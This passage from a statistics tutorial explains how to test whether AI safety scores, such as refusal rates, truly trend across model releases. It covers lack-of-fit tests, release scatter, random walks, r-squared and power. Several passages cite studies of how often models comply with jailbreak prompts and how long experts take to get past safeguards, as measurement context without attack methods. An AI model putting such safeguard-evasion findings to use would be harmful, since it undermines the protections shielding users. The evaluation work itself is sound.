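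But part of the difference between releases is random. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and measured how often each complied with adversarial prompts. They used 25 recipes for the pretraining data, pretrained three models on each recipe, and safety-trained each of those twice, separately. The repeats differed only in their random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%), and models of this size may not be a good guide to frontier models. Still, about half of the variance arose between models built in the same way from the same data.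 A developer who repeated an entire training process would probably get a somewhat different safety score, so a good score for one release may be partly luck.

Most claims about trends depend on the process question. Someone who says that newer models are safer usually expects the next one to be safer still, or credits the developer's methods. Testing the slope against run noise alone can't support either inference.

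The same choice comes up when evaluators rank AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models across scaffolds. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from testing only a few scaffolds. Similarly, running the same five releases more times can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only five releases.

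### How far the releases scatter

The *lack-of-fit test* checks whether run noise alone explains the distances of the five means from the line. It compares two estimates of the noise, one from those distances and one from the differences between runs of the same release. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* explains that the test requires repeated measurements under identical conditions, because without them there is no independent estimate of the noise. The test therefore can't be applied to a published chart with a single run per release.

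| Part of the residual variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release means around the line (lack of fit) | 25.6 | 3 | 8.53 |
| Runs around their release mean (pure error) | 15.0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Total | 40.6 | 18 | 2.26 |

Each mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. If the true refusal rates lay exactly on a straight line, both mean squares would estimate the run variance and their ratio *F* would be close to 1. Here *F* = 8.53/1.00 = 8.53 on 3 and 15 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.0015, so run noise is too small to explain the departures from the line.

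Release scatter is a more natural explanation for the large *F* here than a curved relationship, because the residuals don't look much like a smooth curve. Textbooks usually interpret a large *F* as a sign of curvature, and safety scores could follow a curve, for example if refusal rates level off as they approach 100%. The test also can't rule out service drift.

To turn *F* into an amount of scatter, we need to know what the lack-of-fit mean square estimates. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* gives its expected value as the run variance plus a term for the true distances from the line. Let σ² be the run variance, τ² the variance of the release scatter and *K* the number of runs per release. The mean of *K* runs varies around the line with variance τ² + σ²/*K*, and the lack-of-fit sum counts each squared distance *K* times, so

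$$E(\text{lack-of-fit mean square}) = \sigma^2 + K\tau^2$$

With our numbers, 8.53 = 1 + 4τ², so τ² = 1.88 and the release scatter τ is 1.37 points. A typical release's true refusal rate is therefore more than a point above or below the trend line, for reasons other than run noise.

That estimate is very rough because it has only three degrees of freedom. If we treat the run variance as known, the 95% interval for the release scatter is about 0.7 to 5.4 points.

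The calculation also shows why the simple slope test on the five means works. The *s*² of 2.13 that we estimated from the residuals is the sum of the release scatter (1.88) and the run noise left after averaging four runs (0.25). Because the residuals already contain both kinds of noise, the test needs only one score per release, and an evaluator needs repeated runs only to separate the two.

Survey statisticians use the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(*K* − 1), to measure how much information is lost when observations come in groups of *K*, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the idea to AI evaluation. In our example ρ = 1.88/2.88 = 0.65, so the design effect is 1 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.96. Dividing 20 by 2.96 gives 6.8, so the 20 runs contain about as much information on the trend as seven runs that each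 came from a different release.

### A model with both kinds of noise

A *mixed model* puts release scatter and run noise into one equation. For run *j* of release *i*,

$$y_{ij} = a + b x_i + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *u* is the amount by which a release's true score differs from the line, and *e* is run noise. All runs of a release share the same *u*, which statisticians call a *random effect*. The variance of the slope is then

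$$\text{Var}(b) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{1.88 + 0.25}{10} = 0.213$$

The square root is 0.462, which equals the standard error from the test on the five means. When every release has the same number of runs, the mixed model adds nothing to the simple test. It is more useful when some releases have 4 runs and others have 40, or when the data cover several developers. Nakao and Takemoto used this type of regression to adjust for model size and family.

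Some programs' default settings can undo the benefit by comparing the ratio of 3.03 with the normal distribution, which would give p = 0.002 instead of 0.056. Other common methods for grouped data also give too many false positives when there are few groups. *GYROval* puts the minimum at about 50 groups and warns that, with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. With five releases, the evaluator should check that the program is using 3 degrees of freedom.

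*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian multilevel models for AI evaluations. The models arrange the data in levels, such as answers within prompts within topics, and estimate the variation at each level. Estimates for groups with little data also draw on data from other groups, which is called *partial pooling*. The researchers argue that models without such levels tend to overstate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions.

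Luettgau and colleagues give an example that resembles our problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all 8,025 answers has a tiny standard error, but it is closer to the reasoning score because that set is larger. Their statistical model instead put the overall score halfway between the two domains, with an interval that covered both scores. The interval was that wide because the model had only two domains to generalize from, even though thousands of answers measured performance in each one precisely.

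They recommend their approach particularly for small datasets, with fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation. Partial pooling helps when there are few runs per release, but when there are few releases, the result depends heavily on the *prior*, the range of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. In the example above, the prior for the spread between domains gave 95% probability to values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). Our release scatter of 1.37 points, at a refusal rate of 93%, is about 0.21 on that scale. An evaluator who copied the prior would assume that scatter this large is unlikely, and would probably get too narrow an interval for the slope. It would be better to base the prior on how much releases scattered in other families, and to show how the result changes under a wider prior.

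### Dates, shapes and influential releases

The result of a slope test can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows release order or release date. The two are equivalent in the invented series because its releases are equally spaced. Suppose the same five scores had come from releases in months 0, 2, 4, 12 and 14. The slope against date would be 0.37 points per month with a p-value of 0.03, while the p-value against release order would still be 0.056. Order makes sense for a claim about what happens from one version to the next, and date for a claim about the pace of progress or a comparison between developers. An evaluator should choose between them before looking at the scores.

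The test also assumes a straight line, which can't continue forever because refusal rates can't exceed 100%. Our line would reach 100% at the eighth release. This limit hardly matters over a few releases in the low nineties, but a series that climbs from 60% to 98% will usually flatten towards the end.

A single release can have a large influence on a short series. Removing releases one at a time gives a quick check:

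| Release left out | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.056 |
| First | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Third | 1.4 | 0.034 |
| Last | 1.3 | 0.24 |

The slope barely changes when any one release is left out, so no single release is responsible for its upward direction. The p-value changes a great deal, and leaving out the third release makes the trend significant. That release's low score is also the best evidence we have that scores scatter around the trend line. To exclude it as an outlier, an evaluator would need a reason unrelated to the score, such as a record that the filters were broken on the day of the test.

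Releases at the ends of the series have the most influence on the slope. If the last score were 5 points too high, the slope would be one point too steep. The early end often has less data because evaluators have fewer old models to test. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), a study of 69 models over three years, checked influence with *Cook's distance*, which measures how far the fitted line moves when one observation is removed. The most influential observations were concentrated in the earliest periods, which had the fewest models.

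### When each release builds on the last

The assumption most likely to fail is that releases scatter independently around the line. Developers often build a release on an earlier one by continuing its training or redoing only the last stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 entries from 17 model families, including continued-pretraining releases and architectural branches.

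Related models behave alike. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) used methods from genetics to build family trees of 156 models from their outputs alone. The trees matched the known relationships well, and a model's position in them predicted its benchmark scores. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two models with the same base model (the result of pretraining, before any safety training) shared a data recipe and a pretraining run. Those two factors together accounted for 81% of the variance in how often models complied.

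Suppose the first three invented releases share one base model and the last two share another. The two groups average 91.3% and 95.5%. The upward slope could then come mostly from the one change of base model, and two base models are too few to estimate how much base models normally differ.

The extreme case is a *random walk*, where each release's score is the previous release's score plus a random step that is equally likely to be up or down. There is no trend, but the steps accumulate. If the first two steps happen to be upward, they raise every later score, and the series can look like steady progress.

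Standard tests handle such data badly. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 points long, and tested whether one predicted the other. At the 5% level, the test found a relationship about three quarters of the time. They calculated that *t* would have to exceed about 11, rather than the usual 2, to be significant. Fitting a line against time causes the same problem. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, a line fitted to a trendless random walk accounts for about 44% of its variation on average, however long the series is. The paper also found that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory behind these failures for long series.

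Even with only five releases, if the scores follow a random walk, the usual formula underestimates the slope's standard error by a factor of about 2.4. A slope test at the 5% level then gives a false positive about 28% of the time.

Granger and Newbold recommended analysing the changes between successive points instead of the values themselves. In their simulations, this cut the false positive rate from 76% to 8%. The changes in the invented series are +3, −2, +4 and +1. Their mean is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.32, so *t* = 1.13 and p = 0.34. This test is too conservative if the scores scatter independently around a line, because the mean change depends only on the first and last scores.

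Most series probably fall somewhere between independent scatter and a random walk. A new release may inherit some of its predecessor's weaknesses, but developers also redo the safety training, which should stop old deviations from persisting indefinitely. Environmental scientists have a standard model for this kind of partial dependence. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied long records of quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, where a high value one month tends to follow a high value the month before. They let φ (phi) be the correlation between successive deviations from the trend line. For the same total amount of noise, dependence multiplies the standard error of the slope by approximately

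$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}$$

If φ is 0.5, the factor is √3, or 1.73. The standard error in our example would grow from 0.462 to 0.80 and *t* would fall to 1.75, giving a p-value of about 0.18. The formula is an approximation for long series. We can calculate the exact probabilities for five releases if we assume no trend and ignore run noise, which is small here.

| Dependence between successive releases | Chance of a *t* of at least 3.03 in either direction |
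|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| φ = 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Random walk | 0.30 |

Five scores are too few to determine which row applies. The obvious way to estimate φ is to multiply each residual by the next one, add up the four products and divide by the sum of the squared residuals, which gives −4.16/6.4 = −0.65. A negative φ means that a release above the trend line tends to be followed by one below it. But fitting a line through so few points often forces neighbouring residuals to have opposite signs, so this estimate averages −0.4 even when the five releases are independent. Taking −0.65 at face value would give a correction factor of 0.46, reduce the standard error to 0.21 and make the trend look highly significant.

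φ is hard to estimate even from much longer series. Weatherhead and colleagues note that a few years of data are enough to estimate the size of the noise, but estimating φ takes considerably longer. In one of their examples, an analyst who estimates φ from 24 monthly ozone measurements gets a 95% interval of 9 to 20 years for the time needed to detect a trend.

Economists disagree about how well a correction works, even when there is enough data to attempt one. McCallum replied to Granger and Newbold that a careful researcher would notice the dependence and re-estimate with a correction. In McCallum's simulations, this brought false positives back to nearly the right rate in several typical cases. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* found that a standard correction only partly removed the bias when the explanatory variable was time, as it is in tests of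 safety trends.

With only a handful of releases, the best evidence about dependence comes from outside the scores. If the developer discloses which releases share a base model, an evaluator can give each base model its own random effect or use only one release from each. Otherwise, it makes sense to report the p-value under several values of φ. For the invented series, the trend isn't significant under any of the three assumptions in the table.

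## R-squared and significance are different quantities

Charts of safety scores often show an r-squared value next to the trend line. That value alone can't prove or rule out a trend. In the invented series, r-squared is 0.75, but the slope just misses significance. With 100 independent models, the slope would be significant at an r-squared of only 0.05 (p ≈ 0.025).

*R-squared*, or r², is the share of the variation in the plotted scores that the fitted line accounts for. Suppose we had to guess the five invented scores. If we guess the average of 93% every time, our squared errors add up to 9 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. If we guess the height of the line at each release, they add up to 6.4. The University of Toronto's *The Coefficient of Determination* calls these 6.4 the residual sum of squares, and the other 19.6 the regression sum of squares. With ŷ for the height of the line,

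$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{6.4}{26} = 0.75$$

For a straight-line fit, r² is also the square of the correlation between release number and score. Squaring removes the sign, so a steady decline in safety can have the same r² as a steady improvement.

### From r-squared to a p-value

Let *S* be the total sum of squares, here 26. The line accounts for *r*²*S* of it, which equals *b*²Σ(*x* − x̄)², or 1.4² × 10 = 19.6. The remainder, (1 − *r*²)*S*, is the residual sum of squares, and dividing it by *n* − 2 gives *s*². Since *t* is the slope divided by its standard error,

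$$t^2 = \frac{b^2 \sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{s^2} = \frac{r^2 S}{(1 - r^2)S/(n-2)} = \frac{r^2 (n-2)}{1 - r^2}$$

In the invented series, *t*² = 0.754 × 3/0.246 = 9.19, so *t* = 3.03, as before. For a given number of releases, a higher r² always means a lower p-value. But the same r² can be strong evidence of a trend in a long series and almost no evidence in a short one.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest r² that reaches p = 0.05. It is *t*\*²/(*t*\*² + *n* − 2), where *t*\* is the value that *t* has to exceed.

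| Releases | Smallest r² with p = 0.05 | Average r² if there is no trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last column is 1/(*n* − 1). It is well above zero for short series because a line can always be tilted to fit some of the scatter. When there is no trend, r² will be 0.75 or higher a third of the time with three releases, and roughly one time in a thousand with ten.

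The table and the slope test both assume that scores scatter independently around the line. If scores followed a random walk instead, r² would average 0.44 even without a trend, so clearing the threshold for 50 releases would be very weak evidence of one.

Scores from the vendor Superagent (2025) show how a high r² can mislead. On its Lamb-Bench test, four successive Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 4.5, scored 83, 78, 79 and 76, and Superagent concluded that Claude models "trend downward". The slope is −2 points per release and r² is 0.77, slightly higher than in our invented series. But with only four models, p is 0.12 and the 95% interval for the slope runs from −5.3 to +1.3 points per release. Five GPT models scored 69, 87, 74, 83 and 79. Their slope is +1.6, almost as steep in the other direction, but r² is 0.13 and p is 0.56.

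A low r² can be statistically significant when there are many data points. The weak correlations in the study of ChatGPT health conversations correspond to r² values between 0.003 and 0.046, but they were highly significant because the study had thousands of conversations. It had far fewer models, so we can't infer from that significance whether the next model will do worse. The correlation across the 26 proprietary models in the hospital-robot study is only just significant. Squaring the rank correlation of −0.403 gives 0.16, slightly above the significance threshold of 0.15 for 26 models, which is consistent with the reported p-value of 0.041.

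### Small rises, single steps and old models

R-squared doesn't depend on the size of the slope. As UC San Diego's *Bivariate linear relationships* explains, the correlation is the slope after we convert both variables to standard deviations, which discards the units. A rise of 10 points per release and a rise of 0.1 points per release can therefore have the same R-squared.

Suppose each of five releases refuses one more of the 400 prompts than the last, so that the averages are 95, 95.25, 95.5, 95.75 and 96 percent. R-squared is 1, although the total gain is only one percentage point. The ordinary slope test also goes wrong, because all the residuals are zero, which makes the standard error zero and the slope look infinitely significant.

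But run noise alone gives each average a standard error of 0.5 points, so the perfectly straight line must be luck. Calculated from that noise, the slope's standard error is 0.158 and p is about 0.11. When the residuals are much smaller than run noise would produce, it makes sense to use the run noise as the minimum error in the test.

R-squared is also a poor guide to whether a straight line is the right shape. If the five scores were 90, 90, 90, 96 and 96, r² would be 0.75 and p would be 0.058, almost exactly as in our series. The fitted slope is 1.8 points per release, but one release improved by 6 points and the others didn't improve at all. With ten releases, the first five at 90 and the last five at 96, r² is 0.76 and p is 0.001. The later releases do score higher, but one new filter could have caused the whole difference, and there is no reason to expect a further gain from the eleventh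 release.

The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* gives a similar demonstration with simulated data, in which a straight line had an r² of 0.85 even though the true relationship was a steep curve. Conversely, Penn State's *Simple Linear Regression* warns that r² can be zero even when the points follow a curve perfectly. Scores of 96, 93, 92, 93 and 96 lie exactly on a parabola, but a straight line fitted to them has an r² of zero. An evaluator who looked only at r² would miss both the decline and the recovery.

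A single extreme release can produce nearly all of the fit. Macmillan's *Interpreting Correlation and Regression* advises making a scatterplot before any calculation for this reason. Suppose an evaluator has one old model that refused 60% of the prompts, and four recent ones:

| Release date (month) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 30 | 93 |
| 32 | 91 |
| 34 | 94 |
| 36 | 92 |

R-squared is 0.97 and p is 0.002, but without the old model the slope and r² are both exactly zero. The chart is good evidence that recent models refuse more than the old one did, but it shows no sign of progress over the last six months. This would be obvious in a plot but not in a table of r² and p-values.

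### Averaging, longer spans and other scales

Averaging runs raises r² without changing the slope. If we fit the line to all 20 runs of the invented series, it accounts for 78.4 of the total sum of squares of 119, so r² is 0.66. On the five release means, r² is 0.75, because averaging removes the differences between runs of the same release, which no line could fit.

The 20-run fit has both the lower r² and the much lower p-value. We rejected its *t* of 5.9 earlier because it treats 20 runs as 20 releases. Using r² as a rough measure of the strength of evidence would rank the two fits in the opposite order from using p-values, and neither ranking would reflect a difference in the models.

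Extra runs can't raise r² to 1, because the scatter between releases remains. If the slope stayed at 1.4, r² would level off at about 0.78. Averaging over models can raise r² more than extra runs do. A chart with one point per year, each the mean of dozens of models, can have an r² close to 1 even if models from the same year differ greatly.

R-squared also grows with the span of dates. Suppose the invented releases came out a month apart, so that scores rose by 1.4 points per month. We can keep that pace and the same five residuals and change only the time between releases:

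| Months between releases | Slope per release (points) | r² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.92 | 0.009 |

R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the trend line accounts for, is higher when the scores have had longer to rise, even if they are just as far from the line. In a University of Virginia Library experiment, R-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.15 when the horizontal axis covered 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 10, although the underlying slope and the average squared residual were the same.

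The drop in the p-value is legitimate, because a longer span gives a more precise estimate of the slope. But if one developer's chart goes back further than another's, its higher r² is not evidence that its progress is faster or steadier.

Both r² and the p-value also depend on the scale of the scores. The same article shows that r² values are not comparable before and after a transformation such as taking logarithms. In its example, the transformation made the data fit the assumptions of the regression better, but r² fell slightly. For refusal rates, the usual alternative to percentages is log-odds. On that scale, r² for the invented series is 0.78 instead of 0.75, and the p-value is 0.046 instead of 0.056, so the trend becomes "significant" without any new data. I would put no weight on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls, but an evaluator who tries both scales and reports the better one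 is cheating, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators should choose a scale before looking at the scores, just as they should with the choice between release order and date.

### Two published values

Phare is a safety benchmark from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Its four modules cover hallucination, harmfulness, bias, and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* plots more than 50 models by release date. In March 2026, it showed R² = 0.00 for the bias module, beside a caption that began "Recent models are generally safer". In August, the chart of overall scores showed R² = 0.27 with the same caption.

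The caption fits the overall scores reasonably well. With 50 independent models, an r² of 0.27 would give *t* = 4.2 and p ≈ 0.0001. Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs* put the number of models at 71 by July, which would make the p-value smaller. The models are not really independent, because they come from only ten developers. The trend would still be significant if they carried as much information as 15 independent models.

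Release date is still a weak predictor of any particular model's score. An r² of 0.27 means that predicting scores from the trend line instead of the overall average reduces the typical error by about 15%, since √(1 − 0.27) is about 0.85.

The caption is wrong about bias, or at least badly placed. It lists misinformation, factuality and one type of jailbreak as exceptions to the trend, but not bias. The R-squared for bias rounds to 0.00, so it must be below 0.005, which with 50 models puts p above 0.6. Noisy measurement probably doesn't explain this, because the module has about 2,400 private test samples, according to Giskard's *Methodology*. Models clearly differ in their bias scores, but the differences don't follow release date.

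This doesn't prove that there is no trend. With 50 models and an observed correlation near zero, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.3 in either direction. A flat trend across the whole market can also hide progress by individual developers. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reported little to no progress on bias across model generations, but also that the latest models from Anthropic and DeepSeek had improved.

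Berenstein described modest improvement on harmful content. On factuality, none of the newest flagship models was significantly better than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Progress on one module and stagnation on another can easily produce an overall r² of 0.27, so the overall figure isn't a reliable measure of any single module.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. It reported "minimal correlation" (R² = 0.097) and concluded that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards. This comparison has capability instead of time on the horizontal axis, but the formula for *t* is the same.

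The report gives no count of the models in the chart. For its methods, it cites *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the joint paper with the security company Gray Swan. That paper tested 19 models. If the chart shows the same 19, *t* is 1.35 and p is about 0.19. An r² of 0.097 would need about 41 models to be significant.

The correlation could be due to chance, but we can't conclude that it is minimal. An r² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and with 19 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The joint paper calls the correlation "non-negligible", with more capable models somewhat less vulnerable, but argues that it does not hold for individual models. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. These exceptions support the Institute's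 conclusion better than the r² does, because "not reliably" only requires that some capable models have weak safeguards.

Elsewhere in its report, the UK AI Security Institute compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. The difference is large, but two data points are too few to test for a trend, because a line through two points always has an r² of 1 and leaves no degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter.

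### What to report with a trend line

A good summary of the invented series would be: "Over five releases, the average refusal rate rose by 1.4 points per release (95% interval −0.07 to 2.87). Releases scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points." The slope shows how fast scores rose, and the interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. Readers also need the number of releases, since "20 runs" could mean 20 models run once each or five models run several times.

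An r² of 0.75 does not show how uncertain a forecast for the next release is. The fitted line gives 97.2% for the sixth release, but a 95% prediction interval, which allows for scatter as well as uncertainty about the line, extends down to about 90.5%. A sixth release that scored below the second would not be surprising.

Some statisticians would leave out r². The University of Virginia Library quotes Cosma Shalizi of Carnegie Mellon University on its usefulness: "I have never found a situation where it helped at all." It may help with published safety charts, because many of them print r² but no standard error. A reader who can count the points can calculate *t* from r² and the number of points, then divide the slope by *t* to get the standard error.

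## Power: more runs or more releases

The slope test on the invented series gave p = 0.056. That could mean there is no trend, or that five releases were too few to detect one. The second explanation is more plausible if the test has low *power*, the probability of finding a trend of a given size when it exists. Power depends on the true slope, the noise, the number of releases and the significance threshold, so an evaluator can estimate it before running any tests.

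Suppose refusal rates really rise by 1.4 points per release, with the release scatter of 1.37 points and the run noise of 1 point that we found earlier. With five releases and four runs each, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a power of about 54%, so an evaluator would miss this trend almost half the time.

### What repetition can buy

The formula for the slope's variance that we derived earlier divides by Σ(*x* − x̄)². For *n* equally spaced releases numbered 1 to *n*, the average number is (*n* + 1)/2, so

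$$\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6} - \frac{n(n+1)^2}{4} = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}$$

With release scatter τ, run noise σ and *K* runs per release, the variance of the slope is therefore

$$\text{Var}(b) = \frac{12\,(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*K* divides only σ², so more runs reduce the run noise in each mean but don't change τ². Rerunning a model can't change how far its true score lies from the line. In our example, the bracketed term is 2.88 with one run per release, 2.13 with four and 1.88 with unlimited runs. Going from one run per release to unlimited runs would reduce the slope's standard error from 0.54 to 0.43 points, or by 19%.

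The number of releases has a much larger effect because the variance of the slope falls roughly with the cube of that number. Another release adds a data point and lengthens the series, and both make the slope estimate more precise. Going from five releases to six raises *n*(*n*² − 1) from 120 to 210, which cuts the variance by 43%. It also adds a degree of freedom, which lowers the value *t* has to exceed from 3.18 to 2.78.

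To calculate power, we first divide the true slope by its standard error, which gives 1.4/0.462 = 3.03 for five releases with four runs each. When the true slope isn't zero, *t* follows a *noncentral t distribution*, which is centred near this ratio instead of near zero. Power is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is significant. The table gives the power of other designs, and its last column shows how steep the true slope must be for each to reach 80% power, the conventional target.

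| Releases | Power, 1 run each (%) | Power, 4 runs each (%) | Power, unlimited runs (%) | Slope with 80% power, 4 runs each (points per release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 43 | 54 | 59 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 73 | 85 | 88 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 93 | 98 | 99 | 1.0 |

Adding a sixth release with four runs raises the power from 54% to 85%. Six releases with one run each give more power than five releases with any number of runs.

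Evaluators can't make a developer release another model, but they can sometimes add an older one to the series. A model just before the first release adds as much power as one just after the last, provided it belongs to the same trend. Evaluators can test the older model only while it is still available. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reuses another group's results for Gemini 1.5 because Google no longer serves that model.

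These percentages depend on a very uncertain estimate of the release scatter. Its 95% interval ran from about 0.7 to 5.4 points, and over that range the power of five releases with four runs each falls from above 90% to 9%. The power calculation also assumes that releases scatter independently around the line. It would be better to estimate the scatter from several other model families than from one short series.

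It is also a mistake to calculate power from the observed slope and scatter after the test and treat it as new information, because for a given number of releases the p-value already determines the result. A series with a p-value near 0.05 will always appear to have had a power of about one half. Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, stresses that power depends on specified true values and not on sample estimates.

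Repeated runs also have limited benefit in other AI evaluations. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much two rounds of revision changed the performance of a harness, another name for a scaffold. The study had 27 lineages, each with its own sequence of revisions. The smallest average change it could detect with 80% power was about 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats would have lowered that only to about 5.9 points, because the lineages differed from each other. Even evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000.

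Repeated runs can make a single model's score only so precise, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. About 80% of the problems were passed every time or failed every time, so rerunning them added little. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They still recommend two or three runs, because an evaluator with a single run can't tell how much of the variation is run noise. Similarly, for a series of releases, a few runs each are enough to estimate the run noise, and after that, adding releases usually increases power more than adding runs.

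### When more runs are the better purchase

The advice reverses when run noise is much larger than release scatter. Suppose the true slope is still 1.4 points per release and the scatter is only 0.5 points, but single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. Run noise that large could easily occur in a test with fewer than a hundred borderline scenarios.

| Design | Power (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 releases, 1 run each | 18 |
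| 6 releases, 1 run each | 32 |
| 5 releases, 4 runs each | 48 |
| 5 releases, 16 runs each | 89 |

Here, three extra runs of each existing release add more power than another release would. They can also be done now, while the next release may be months away.

Repeats can have a second benefit if release scatter is negligible. The differences between runs and the distances from the line then both measure run noise, so the evaluator can pool them. Gerrodette's reply gives the degrees of freedom as *kn* − 2 for *k* replicates at each of *n* points. Five releases with four runs each would therefore have 18 degrees of freedom instead of 3, which would raise the power in the table's third row from 48% to about 75%.

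This approach is risky because the evaluator has to know that the scatter between releases is negligible. A non-significant lack-of-fit test on five releases is poor evidence of that, because it also has little power. If the scatter is not negligible, using the trend test is pseudoreplication, because it counts runs of the same release as independent evidence of a trend.

Adding runs is also the right choice when the question is only whether two particular systems differ, because scatter between releases doesn't affect that comparison. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the agent. Using the median of 1.5 points, they calculated that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents with 80% power takes 9 runs of each, and detecting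 a 1-point difference takes 36.

Bjarnason and colleagues also list one run per agent as enough to detect a 10-point difference. That is true if the evaluator already knows the noise between runs from elsewhere, because one run of each agent provides no estimate of it.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to justify their number of repetitions, for example with a power analysis. Researchers who claim a trend should justify their number of releases in the same way.

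### The usual formula is too optimistic for short series

Ecologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often have only a few annual counts of an animal population. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived formulas for the power of a slope test on equally spaced surveys. In our notation, with *s*² for the variance of each mean around the line, the condition for 80% power is

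$$\frac{b^2\, n(n^2-1)}{12} \geq s^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2$$

For 80% power, the true slope should be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is the usual threshold of 1.96 plus 0.84, the extra distance that puts 80% of a normal distribution above the threshold.

For the invented series with four runs per release, the left side of the formula is 1.4² × 10 = 19.6 and the right side is 2.13 × 7.84 = 16.7, so by the formula five releases are enough. The formula's normal approximation gives a power of 86%, but the true power is 54%.

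The formula treats *s* as known, but with five releases it is estimated imprecisely, from only three degrees of freedom. This is why the threshold for *t* was 3.18 instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the true slope has to be about 4.25 standard errors from zero, not 2.8.

Gerrodette's own example shows the same problem. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service considered counting California sea otters from the air, with a typical counting error of 13% per flight. Gerrodette's original method gave five annual surveys of one flight each a power of 0.72 to detect growth of 10% a year. Link and Hatfield objected in 1990 that such calculations overestimate power in small samples. In a 1991 reply, Gerrodette used the noncentral *t* distribution and got a power of about 0.42 for the same surveys.

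Gerrodette defended using the normal distribution for surveys where extensive sampling has already established the variance of each count. That is reasonable if counting error is the main source of noise. But the original paper had already warned that replicate counts give only a minimum estimate of the variation around a trend, because they miss real fluctuations in the population.

The defence doesn't work for our releases because the corresponding real fluctuation is release scatter, which we can estimate only from the five releases. The normal formula is fine for long series, though. With the 27 lineages of the harness study, it gave a detectable change of 6.4 points, close to the 6.7 from the noncentral *t* distribution.

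### Two, three or four releases

Two releases are too few to estimate release scatter, which a test for a trend in the process requires. Extra runs can show that the two models differ, but not whether a difference of that size is unusual for this developer.

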